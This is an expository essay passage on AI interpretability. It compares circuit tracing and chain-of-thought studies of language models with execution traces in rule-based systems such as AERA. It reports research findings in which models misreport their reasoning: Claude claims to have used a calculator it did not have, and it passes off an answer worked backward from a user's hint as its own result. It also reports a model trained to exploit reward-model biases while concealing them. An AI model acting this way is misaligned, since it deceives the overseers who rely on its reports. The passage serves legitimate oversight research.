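When a language model proposes the rule "a box stops at a wall" instead of "a box stops at column 7", the choice results from billions of calculations on unlabeled numbers. These calculations are not divided into separate rules that an inspector could list. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) acknowledges that Anthropic does not understand how its Claude models do most of what they do. An inspector has to reconstruct the steps from the numbers, which takes a lot of work, or rely on the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, which may not describe how the model reached the answer.

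### Replacing neurons with readable features

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens, and other layers, called MLPs, process that information using units called neurons. Most neurons respond to many unrelated things, which makes them harder to interpret than if each stood for one concept.

Circuit tracing deals with this by substituting something more readable for the MLP layers. *Circuit Tracing* introduced the method on an 18-layer language model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. They proceeded as follows:

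1. They trained a second network, called a transcoder, to reproduce the output of the MLP layers from 30 million *features*, only a few of which are active at any time.
2. They labelled features by looking at passages of text that activate them. A feature that responds to mentions of Texas gets the label "Texas".
3. For a single prompt, they calculated how much each active feature directly raises or lowers the activity of later features and the chances of each possible next token. The result is an *attribution graph*, in which the points are features and the arrows are influences.
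4. They removed the weak influences and grouped features with related meanings by hand.
5. They changed the activity of a group of features in the original model and checked whether its output changed as the graph predicted.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the equations for a simpler transcoder that covers one layer. If h is the list of numbers entering the layer, then

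z = f(W₁h + b₁) and output ≈ W₂z + b₂,

where z lists the activity of each feature, f is a fixed function, and training sets the values of W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂. Most entries in z are zero. In Anthropic's version, a feature can also contribute to the output of later layers. The reconstruction is never perfect. If the true value at some point is 10 and the features supply 8, the researchers add the missing 2 to the graph as an "error node", which nobody can interpret.

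Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". To test this, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then output "Sacramento". The graph also contains a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so a shortcut was operating alongside the two-step inference.

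Some interventions are weaker tests than others. The researchers hold the network's activity fixed up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer are bound to agree with the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in what the model writes.

The graph also describes only one run. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the substitute model can match the original exactly on a given prompt if it includes the error corrections and copies the original's attention patterns. When features fully replaced the original's internal activity, the most likely next token stayed the same on only about half of the prompts.

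Copying the attention patterns also means that the graph cannot show why the model drew on one earlier word and not another. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to explain these patterns and add them to the graphs.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

Although a language model writes one token at a time, it can plan a rhyme before it starts the line. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Their attribution graph showed that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. The "rabbit" features also helped to produce the word "like", through features that respond to comparisons, so the planned last word influenced the words leading up to it.

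When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". In 25 other poems, they activated features for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the chosen word 70 per cent of the time. After "The clouds are gray, the raindrops fall", for example, it wrote "And all the world is wet and green".

Lindsey and colleagues note that working backward from a goal in this way is sometimes called backward chaining. It only partly resembles AERA's backward chaining. In the poem, features for the last word make some earlier words more likely than others, and the researchers did not identify any stored rule that the network ran in reverse.

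Researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have missed the plan.

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same behaviour in five Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They counted a model as planning only if its representation of a later word caused it to write both that word and earlier words that suit it. They point out that reading a future word from a network's activity is not enough, because one could predict the future output of a model that always writes "0, 2, 4, 6", although it has nothing to plan.

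The largest model met both conditions in a simple task. After "Someone who handles financial records is", it wrote "an" rather than "a" because features for "accountant" were already active. Suppressing such features made "an" less likely.

Couplets gave a weaker result. When the researchers activated features for a different rhyme, the larger models switched to it up to about 40 per cent of the time. The rest of the line changed too, but the new wording made the new rhyme no more likely than the original wording did. These models choose a rhyme in advance but show little sign of building a line towards it. Planning improved with size within the Qwen-3 family, so the result is compatible with the one for Claude. Still, it is a reason not to assume that all language models write couplets the same way.

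### Two routes to 95

To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses two parallel paths. One path estimates the sum, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get something near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. The model combines the two results to get 95.

Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it got the answer. It described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. The researchers traced the answer again within this longer conversation and found the same features as before.

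The model's explanation gives a correct way to add the two numbers, so checking the arithmetic would reveal no error, but it isn't faithful to how the model added them. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while its method of adding emerged separately as training adjusted the network.

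The same study shows that the model had learned more than a list of sums. The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic references. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model used this feature to predict the publication year, 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

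### How often tracing gives an answer

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even those graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. When the method works, an experienced researcher can often spot the key steps within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one or two hours, not counting follow-up experiments.

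Tracing can reveal a goal that a model does not mention. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The training also penalised the model for mentioning these biases. A feature representing the biases was active in all 100 short conversations they tested, but in only one when they presented the same text without the conversation format. One bias favoured ending any requested poem with a verse about the poem itself. Suppressing the bias features cut the probability of such a verse from about 48 to 12 per cent. However, Lindsey and colleagues knew what they were looking for, and they warn that their method could easily miss a hidden goal in a model they knew less about.

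Anthropic has since released tools for making attribution graphs of open-weight models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). No later study appears to have repeated the one-in-four count, so it is hard to know whether the success rate has improved. Research in 2026 has instead tested whether reading a model's internal activity helps people or programs predict what it will do.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built an automated system that finds odd behaviour in language models and investigates it by editing the prompt. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing this calculation:

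floor(random × max) + min, where random is at least 0 and less than 1.

With max = 10 and min = 2, the result is between 2 and 11, but Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers. In the example the researchers highlight, it gave 2 to 9. The parameter names caused the error, which appeared in only 1 of 30 answers when the researchers renamed the two parameters "a" and "b".

They then asked a second AI system to predict whether particular edits would change a model's behaviour. It did no better with any of three tools for reading the model's internal activity than with the transcript alone. One of the tools, the natural language autoencoder, describes a network's activity in ordinary words. Its descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour. The researchers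 did not test circuit tracing. They also barred the predicting system from intervening in the network, and such interventions provide the best evidence for circuit tracing.

A description from such an autoencoder can identify what is in the network without explaining how the network uses it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that descriptions are judged by how well the original activity can be reconstructed from them, so a description can pass even if it doesn't include what that activity led to. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, made these tools better at detecting when a hint had misled a model and reduced false claims in the descriptions, but longer training sometimes made the results worse.

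### Written chains of thought

Many language models write out a *chain of thought*, a series of steps that leads to an answer. This text can be part of the computation, because the model takes the tokens it has already written as input when it produces the next one, so it can write down an intermediate result and use it later. But a model can also reach the answer some other way and write steps that don't affect the answer.

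Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku found the square root of 0.64, and the graph of its computation showed that it computed the root as its written steps indicated. In another example, the model needed the cosine of 23,423, which it could not calculate. It wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation.

In a third example, the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The next step after finding the cosine was to multiply it by 5, so the model worked backward from the suggestion:

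4 / 5 = 0.8.

The model then presented 0.8 as the cosine. AERA's backward guards perform the same kind of arithmetic, but AERA labels the result as a sub-goal. In the chain of thought, a number the model needed to reach the suggested answer appears as something it had found out. The graph showed this, but not why the model used the suggestion, because that depended on attention.

Larger studies cannot trace every answer, so they plant a hint and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong answer. If a model switched to that answer, Young counted the hint as having influenced it. The faithfulness rate is

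answers where the chain of thought acknowledges the hint / answers that the hint influenced.

Claude Sonnet 4, as judge, found an acknowledgement in 7,161 of 10,276 cases, or 69.7 per cent. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with model size. Young's second method searched for telltale phrases and referred unclear cases to a panel of three other language models. The table leaves out the sixth hint, which moved the wrong answer to the top of the list without adding any text.

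| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| the model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| a Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| a hidden label gives this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| the automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| someone obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

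The phrase search and Claude Sonnet 4 disagree most on the professor hint. The phrase search counts a chain of thought as acknowledging the hint if it mentions the professor, even if it then argues for the answer on other grounds. Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The results therefore depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement.

The wording of the hints also matters. Young adapted the experiment from one in which Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. In Young's version, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged them 74.8 per cent of the time. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and updates to the model may account for the difference. The rates could also understate faithfulness. Each model answered each question only once without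 a hint, so some of the switches may have been accidental, and a chain of thought that omitted the hint would then have been faithful.

Young also compared the chain of thought with the final answer shown to the user. A rough keyword search found the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. Young interprets this as suppression, but the prompt asked the model to select one option, and a short answer to that prompt need not mention anything else. Whatever the reason, a person who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

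Hints on multiple-choice questions may be an unfavourable test, because a model can copy a suggested letter without any written reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews evidence that chains of thought tend to be faithful when the model needs them to solve the problem. But they can also be "performative", continuing long after the model has reached its answer.

More capable models may rely less on written reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how much they can control what their written reasoning contains. Models that were better at predicting text could do more without written reasoning, and reinforcement learning could increase models' control over its content. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect but expects chains of thought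 to become less useful for monitoring models as their abilities grow.

The UK AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion in December 2026 from its pre-release tests of leading models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

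### Correlations, causes and reasons

AERA's proponents argue that neural networks hold only correlations and cannot give reasons for their outputs. The way language models learn partly supports this argument. Much of their training consists of predicting the next token in existing text, and a cue that merely accompanies a cause may be as useful for prediction as the cause itself. Gemma's mistake about the range is an example. Parameters called "max" and "min" usually mark the ends of a range, but here the arithmetic determined the result, and Gemma relied on the names.

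A system that starts from correlations may still get beyond them. AERA's own rules also begin as observed correlations. A language model rarely intervenes in the world during this kind of training, but the text it learns from includes reports by people who did. If someone has written that turning an electricity meter by hand does not light a lamp, the model can learn this from the report. Language models have also written rules for games, and planners have used those rules to find successful moves, though the surrounding programs checked the rules against what happened in play.

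Interventions in circuit tracing, such as swapping Texas for California, show that one step inside a network causes another, but not whether the network represents causes in the world. If a network had wrongly learned that a turning meter produces light, activating its "meter" features would still reliably make it predict light, and an attribution graph would correctly show that influence.

These experiments contradict a cruder version of the claim, that a network only associates whole inputs with whole outputs. Claude 3.5 Haiku combined two facts to find a state capital, used the same addition step for a sum and an academic reference, and chose words to suit a rhyme it had not yet written.

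Neural networks can sometimes give accurate reasons for their answers. The written steps for the square root matched the computation, and most of the chains of thought in Young's experiment acknowledged the hint. But a stated reason is not guaranteed to be the real one. Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 was fluent and mathematically correct, and researchers needed an attribution graph to discover that the model had used another method.

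Training may make such accounts more reliable. Karvonen and colleagues trained language models to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change their own behaviour. The models improved substantially, even on questions with planted hints, which the training had not included. Training them to write open-ended explanations of their behaviour had weaker and more mixed results. It may therefore be easier to train a model to answer "would your answer change without this hint?" than "why did you give this answer?"

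## What an execution trace lets an inspector check

Researchers had to reconstruct the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku took to add 36 and 59, then test the reconstruction. A rule-based system, by contrast, can record its steps as it runs. The table compares the main cases on four questions about such a record.

| System | Which steps ran? | Why does it have the rule? | Is the rule true? | Can a person follow the record? |
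|---|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | every rule it tried, including failures | author, date and a typed reason for rules added through TEIRESIAS, but rarely the medical grounds | depends on the experts | English text, of limited value to most users |
| AERA | rule, input and output of each visible run | some of the cases for and against it | reliability measures prediction, not causation | linked steps in the Visualizer |
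| Soar | rule firings behind a chunk, if recording is on | the reasoning that the chunk summarises, but little about values learned from reward | only as sound as that reasoning | browsable, though newer chunks are harder to follow |
| NARS | inputs behind a belief, and the steps only if another program logs them | input numbers, up to a cap | frequency and confidence measure support from experience | short stamps in a terse notation |
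| ROCCA (OpenCog) | inference steps, if someone saves them | patterns in its memory of past actions | strength and confidence measure support from experience | unknown |
| PoE-World | simulated moves, if someone saves them | a language model proposed it, for reasons nobody can read | tested against recorded play | about a minute per rule, but over 4,000 lines for one game |
| Language models | partial reconstruction afterwards | training, with no record for each thing learned | no list of rules to check | hours of expert work per prompt, often without a clear result |

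The systems differ most in how well they record which steps ran.

### The recorded step is the step that ran

When AERA makes a prediction, the executive that runs the rule also creates the instantiated model. If the record links a release command and rule M4 to the prediction of an empty hand, then M4 and that command produced the prediction. Claude's account of carrying the 1 had no such connection to how it added. AERA's trace is therefore faithful by construction, provided the executive works correctly. This holds only within the reasoning layer, from the facts in memory to the commands that AERA sends to its devices.

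An inspector can also follow a command up to the drive it serves. Suppose S1, as interviewee, grabs a cube. Going by what its designers report that it learned, the chain would be:

grab the cube → have the cube in hand → move the cube to where the interviewer pointed → hear "thank you" → please the interviewer.

If AERA records backward steps as fully as forward ones, as Nivel and Thórisson's specification requires, an inspector could check that every command serves one of the drives the programmer supplied. A command that could not be traced to a drive would point to a fault. As with MYCIN's tetracycline rule, however, the trace would not show why the rules are sound.

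The inspector could also be another program. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a design in which a second AERA system can take the first one's records as input and control it.

### Where AERA's record stops

The same account describes several mechanisms that limit what a trace contains. It presents them as ways to save time or handle uncertainty, so we mostly have to infer how they affect what an inspector can check.

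In silent mode, AERA hides a run and its prediction from other programs. If a hidden prediction that pre-conditions had blocked comes true, the unexpected result can still lead AERA to build a new rule. Someone who read only the visible records would find the new rule but not the prediction that prompted it. A developer with access to the executive might be able to recover the prediction.

A trace records less about cancelled jobs than about jobs that ran. For each kind of job, the executive periodically reports the percentage it cancelled and the priority below which it cancelled them. If a robot knocks over a cup and its trace contains no prediction of the fall, AERA may have lacked a rule about cups or cancelled the job that would have made the prediction. An inspector who later finds the rule in memory still can't tell which happened, because AERA could have learned the rule from the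 accident. The reported percentages don't show whether that particular job was cancelled.

Old records may also lose their meaning, because an instantiated model contains only a reference to its rule, and AERA may have since deleted that rule. The records may not last either, because each one belongs to a fact that expires. Keeping a full history would require saving both the records and the rules outside AERA's memory.

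AERA keeps some evidence of where a rule came from, because it stores exact cases as pre-conditions, such as the yellow bus on line 19 with plate SX445. An inspector could use these cases to see which observations supported the rule. But AERA drops them when a more general pre-condition does better, so the evidence tends to disappear as the rule improves.

Running the system again may not fill these gaps. The order in which AERA runs jobs depends on its workload, everything it has learned so far and, to some extent, how the operating system schedules its threads. The designers accept this and restrict AERA to tasks that do not require strictly repeatable behaviour. An inspector might want to know whether a robot would have chosen the battery lamp if it had predicted that the meter would turn. If a second run with that prediction added ended differently, the cause could be the prediction,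 a different workload or something the robot had learned since the first run.

The trace also begins after perception has finished. AERA relies on separate devices for tasks such as speech recognition and machine vision. In the recycling interviews, a Microsoft speech recogniser supplied the words S1 received. It made so many errors that the developers discarded any word outside a list of 100. AERA gives every sensor reading a likelihood of 1, so if the recogniser turned "glass" into "plastic", S1 would treat "plastic" as certain. The trace could then show exactly why S1 talked about plastic without showing that the interviewer had asked about glass. AERA can in principle learn to predict when a device will fail, but the designers do not report that S1 did so.

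Within the reasoning layer, a reader still depends on the designers for the meaning of many symbols. A term such as "has_color_component_blue" means whatever the programmer or the device connects it to. S1 would count a sarcastic "thank you" as a success, so a trace that ends in "please the interviewer" does not show that the interviewer was pleased.

The most serious gap may come from the proposal by AERA's designers to compile frequently used sequences of rules into machine code. They do not specify what the compiled code would record. If it recorded only the first input and the last output, the trace would omit the intermediate steps. Soar can save the rule firings behind a chunk, and AERA would need something similar to keep its traces equally detailed.

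### How many records there would be

According to the 2013 account, a deployed AERA system can have thousands of rules, and S1 observed the recycling interviews for about 20 hours. The designers do not report how often rules ran. As an illustration, suppose there were 1,000 rules and each ran once a second:

1,000 rules × 1 record per second × 72,000 seconds = 72 million records.

S1 observed about 8,000 turns of conversation, so this would be 9,000 records per turn. Reading the records for all the turns, at one per second without a break, would take about 2.3 years. The actual number of records could be much lower, because a rule runs only when something matches it, or higher, because several inputs can match one rule at the same time.

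Nobody would read such a trace from beginning to end, and even the rules could be too many to understand. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes two properties that people often confuse. A model is *decomposable* if each part has an intuitive explanation. It is *simulatable* if a person can work through every calculation from input to output in a reasonable time. A set of 1,000 clear rules can be decomposable without being simulatable.

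Lipton concludes that rule-based systems are not intrinsically interpretable, and that an unwieldy list of rules could be less transparent than a compact neural network. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) agrees, and classes a single perceptron, the simplest neural network, as simulatable but a system with too many rules as not simulatable.

### Experiments with readers

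A few experiments have measured how people cope with rules of different lengths. For *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), Narayanan, Chen and colleagues recruited 600 people online. The rules concerned the food and medicine of imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants saw observations, a set of rules and a recommendation, and decided whether the recommendation was consistent with the rules.

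In one experiment, the rule sets had 2, 6 or 10 lines. In another, some lines defined a new concept that later lines used. For example, an alien who is coughing or checking the news counts as "windy". The comparison rule sets put the full condition directly into the rule that needed it.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) extended the study in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. They recruited 900 people and excluded those who failed the practice questions or took too long, which left 367. Besides checking recommendations, these participants made their own and answered "what if" questions. The table shows how much time each change added to a correct answer, with ranges covering the food and medicine versions.

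| Change to the rules | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| one more line | 3.3–3.8 seconds | 1.0–1.2 seconds |
| one more new concept | 4.6–8.4 seconds | 5.9–6.0 seconds |
| separate definitions instead of conditions inside the rules | 11.8–15.3 seconds | 7.9–13.0 seconds |

The time added by an extra line differs about threefold between the studies, so neither figure is a reliable constant. Lage and colleagues' text reports a statistically significant effect of length in the food version, but their results table shows stronger evidence for the medicine version. The results for new concepts are more consistent. In both studies, the changes affected accuracy much less than time, perhaps because the researchers had told participants to put accuracy first.

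Neither group of researchers had expected separate definitions to slow people down. This matters for AERA, which uses many such definitions. In the robot-hand task that Rörbeck analysed, rule M3 requires the hand to be empty and in the same position as another object. M3 refers only to a composite state called S1 (unrelated to the agent of that name), which combines S0 for the hand and S3 for the object. The symbol v0 stands for the hand in S0 but for the object in S3. To see that the hand and object share a position, a reader has to notice that v3 in S0 and v4 in S3 both correspond to v1 in S1.

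AERA's designers chose small components so that the system could replace one without disturbing much else. If the results with alien recipes carry over to AERA, small components also make its rules slower to read.

Participants had the most trouble with "what if" questions, where they had to decide whether a changed observation would alter the correctness of a recommendation. Answering these took about 9 to 21 seconds longer than making a recommendation from the rules. In the experiment on length, the odds of a correct answer were about a fifth to a quarter as high. An inspector needs to answer such questions to find out which observation a decision depended on.

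No rule set in either study had more than about 15 lines, including definitions. If each extra line added 3.5 seconds, checking one decision against 1,000 rules would take nearly an hour. The actual time could be longer, because people would forget earlier rules, or shorter if they could search for the relevant ones.

More recent evidence suggests that people have little trouble with a single short rule. In *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), participants read simplified rules for judging loans and detecting fraud. They correctly identified how a given condition affected the prediction in 92 to 100 per cent of responses. People who worked in finance or risk most often chose a rule that gave only the direction of each effect, while AI researchers preferred one that awarded points. A format that suits AERA's developers may therefore not suit the people who have to check its decisions.

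Reading a trace also means following each step to the next, much like reading a proof. *On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies* (2022) includes a small study of people reading software-generated proofs. In one comparison, 70 per cent found the inference steps easier in a proof from the reasoner Elk, and 20 per cent preferred the steps in a proof optimised for size. Removing steps can evidently make the remaining ones harder to follow.

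It is unclear whether anyone has tested outside inspectors on traces from AERA or NARS. The studies of S1, the robot-hand task and DriftScript included no such test. A direct test would be to plant a false rule, such as "a turning meter causes light", and measure how often inspectors find it with and without the trace.

### Following the chain behind one decision

A long trace may still be easy to inspect, because an inspector rarely needs all of it. To explain why a robot moved its hand, the inspector only has to follow the steps behind that one command. Lipton makes a related point about decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of tests. The number of tests in a tree can grow much faster than the number on any one path. For example, a balanced tree with 1,023 yes-or-no tests uses only 10 of them for each decision.

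Rules that combine several facts can undo this advantage, because each fact may have its own chain of reasoning. Zhao, Subotić and Scholz (2019), in *Provenance for Large-scale Datalog*, measured the effect in a system that analyses Java programs. The system runs about 850 rules forward to work out, among other things, which variables may refer to the same object. One analysis can produce about 26 million conclusions.

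The proof behind a single conclusion can be far too large to read. The researchers reconstructed the proofs of randomly chosen conclusions and found that the first 20 levels of a proof could contain more than 15,000 steps, and that some proofs were over 300 levels deep. They estimated that each further level multiplied the number of steps by about 1.466, so ten more levels would increase 15,000 steps to nearly 700,000.

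Their remedy is to display only a few levels at a time. In their example, a programmer has left a condition out of a rule, so the system wrongly concludes that two variables may refer to the same object. The user displays two levels of the proof and expands the supporting conclusion that looks most suspicious, which reveals the faulty rule. *The KeYmaera X Proof IDE* (2017) describes a tool for mathematical proofs that handles branching in a similar way. It shows one path at a time and puts the other branches in linked tabs, because whole proofs would not fit on the screen.

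This method works if the user can recognise a wrong conclusion, so a false causal rule that predicts well might never look suspicious. A missing conclusion is also harder to explain, because it could have failed to appear for many reasons. To investigate one in the Java tool, the user chooses a rule and suggests values for it, and the tool shows which conditions fail.

AERA's likelihood threshold should keep its chains much shorter than those in the Java analysis. In the earlier example, it stopped a chain at the seventh step. If each of those seven rules needed two facts, and each fact was derived through a full chain of its own, the last prediction would depend on 127 rule runs and 128 starting facts, plus any pre-conditions. An inspector could work through that in an afternoon, so the reply is stronger for AERA than for the Java analysis.

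However, AERA has to save its links while it runs, because its facts expire and its rules disappear, and a later search might not find the steps that actually ran. The Java system stores only a rule number and a height with each conclusion, and searches backward for the supporting steps when someone asks. Zhao and colleagues can rebuild a proof this way because the rules and conclusions are still there when the run has ended. Storing the two numbers multiplies the system's running time by about 1.27 and its memory use by about 1.45. In a small test, storing the supporting steps with every conclusion took up to 100 times as much memory.

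### What the inspectable systems can do

AERA's most demanding published task is still the 2013 recycling interview, which used a vocabulary of 100 words. Later tests of AERA involved a simulated arm and a few objects. The NARS examples described earlier are smaller. MYCIN gave medical advice, and Soar has controlled robots and large simulations, but people wrote all of MYCIN's rules and many of Soar's.

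By late 2026, language models could hold a conversation on almost any subject and write working programs, and agents that relied on them had completed every public game in ARC-AGI-3. No system that learns causal rules without a language model has shown a comparable range.

The comparison is uneven because S1 had only its seed and 20 hours of observation, while a language model learns from far more text than a person could read in a lifetime. S1's result may be impressive for so little experience, but someone choosing a system for a practical task will usually care more about what the system can do.

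The difference in ability also limits what we can learn about inspection from AERA's traces. Its published examples are so simple that a person can often guess the reason for an action without reading the trace, as when a robot releases a cube before picking up a sphere. A trace would be more valuable for a decision that surprised an expert, but nobody has yet shown that AERA can make such decisions and leave a trace the expert can follow.
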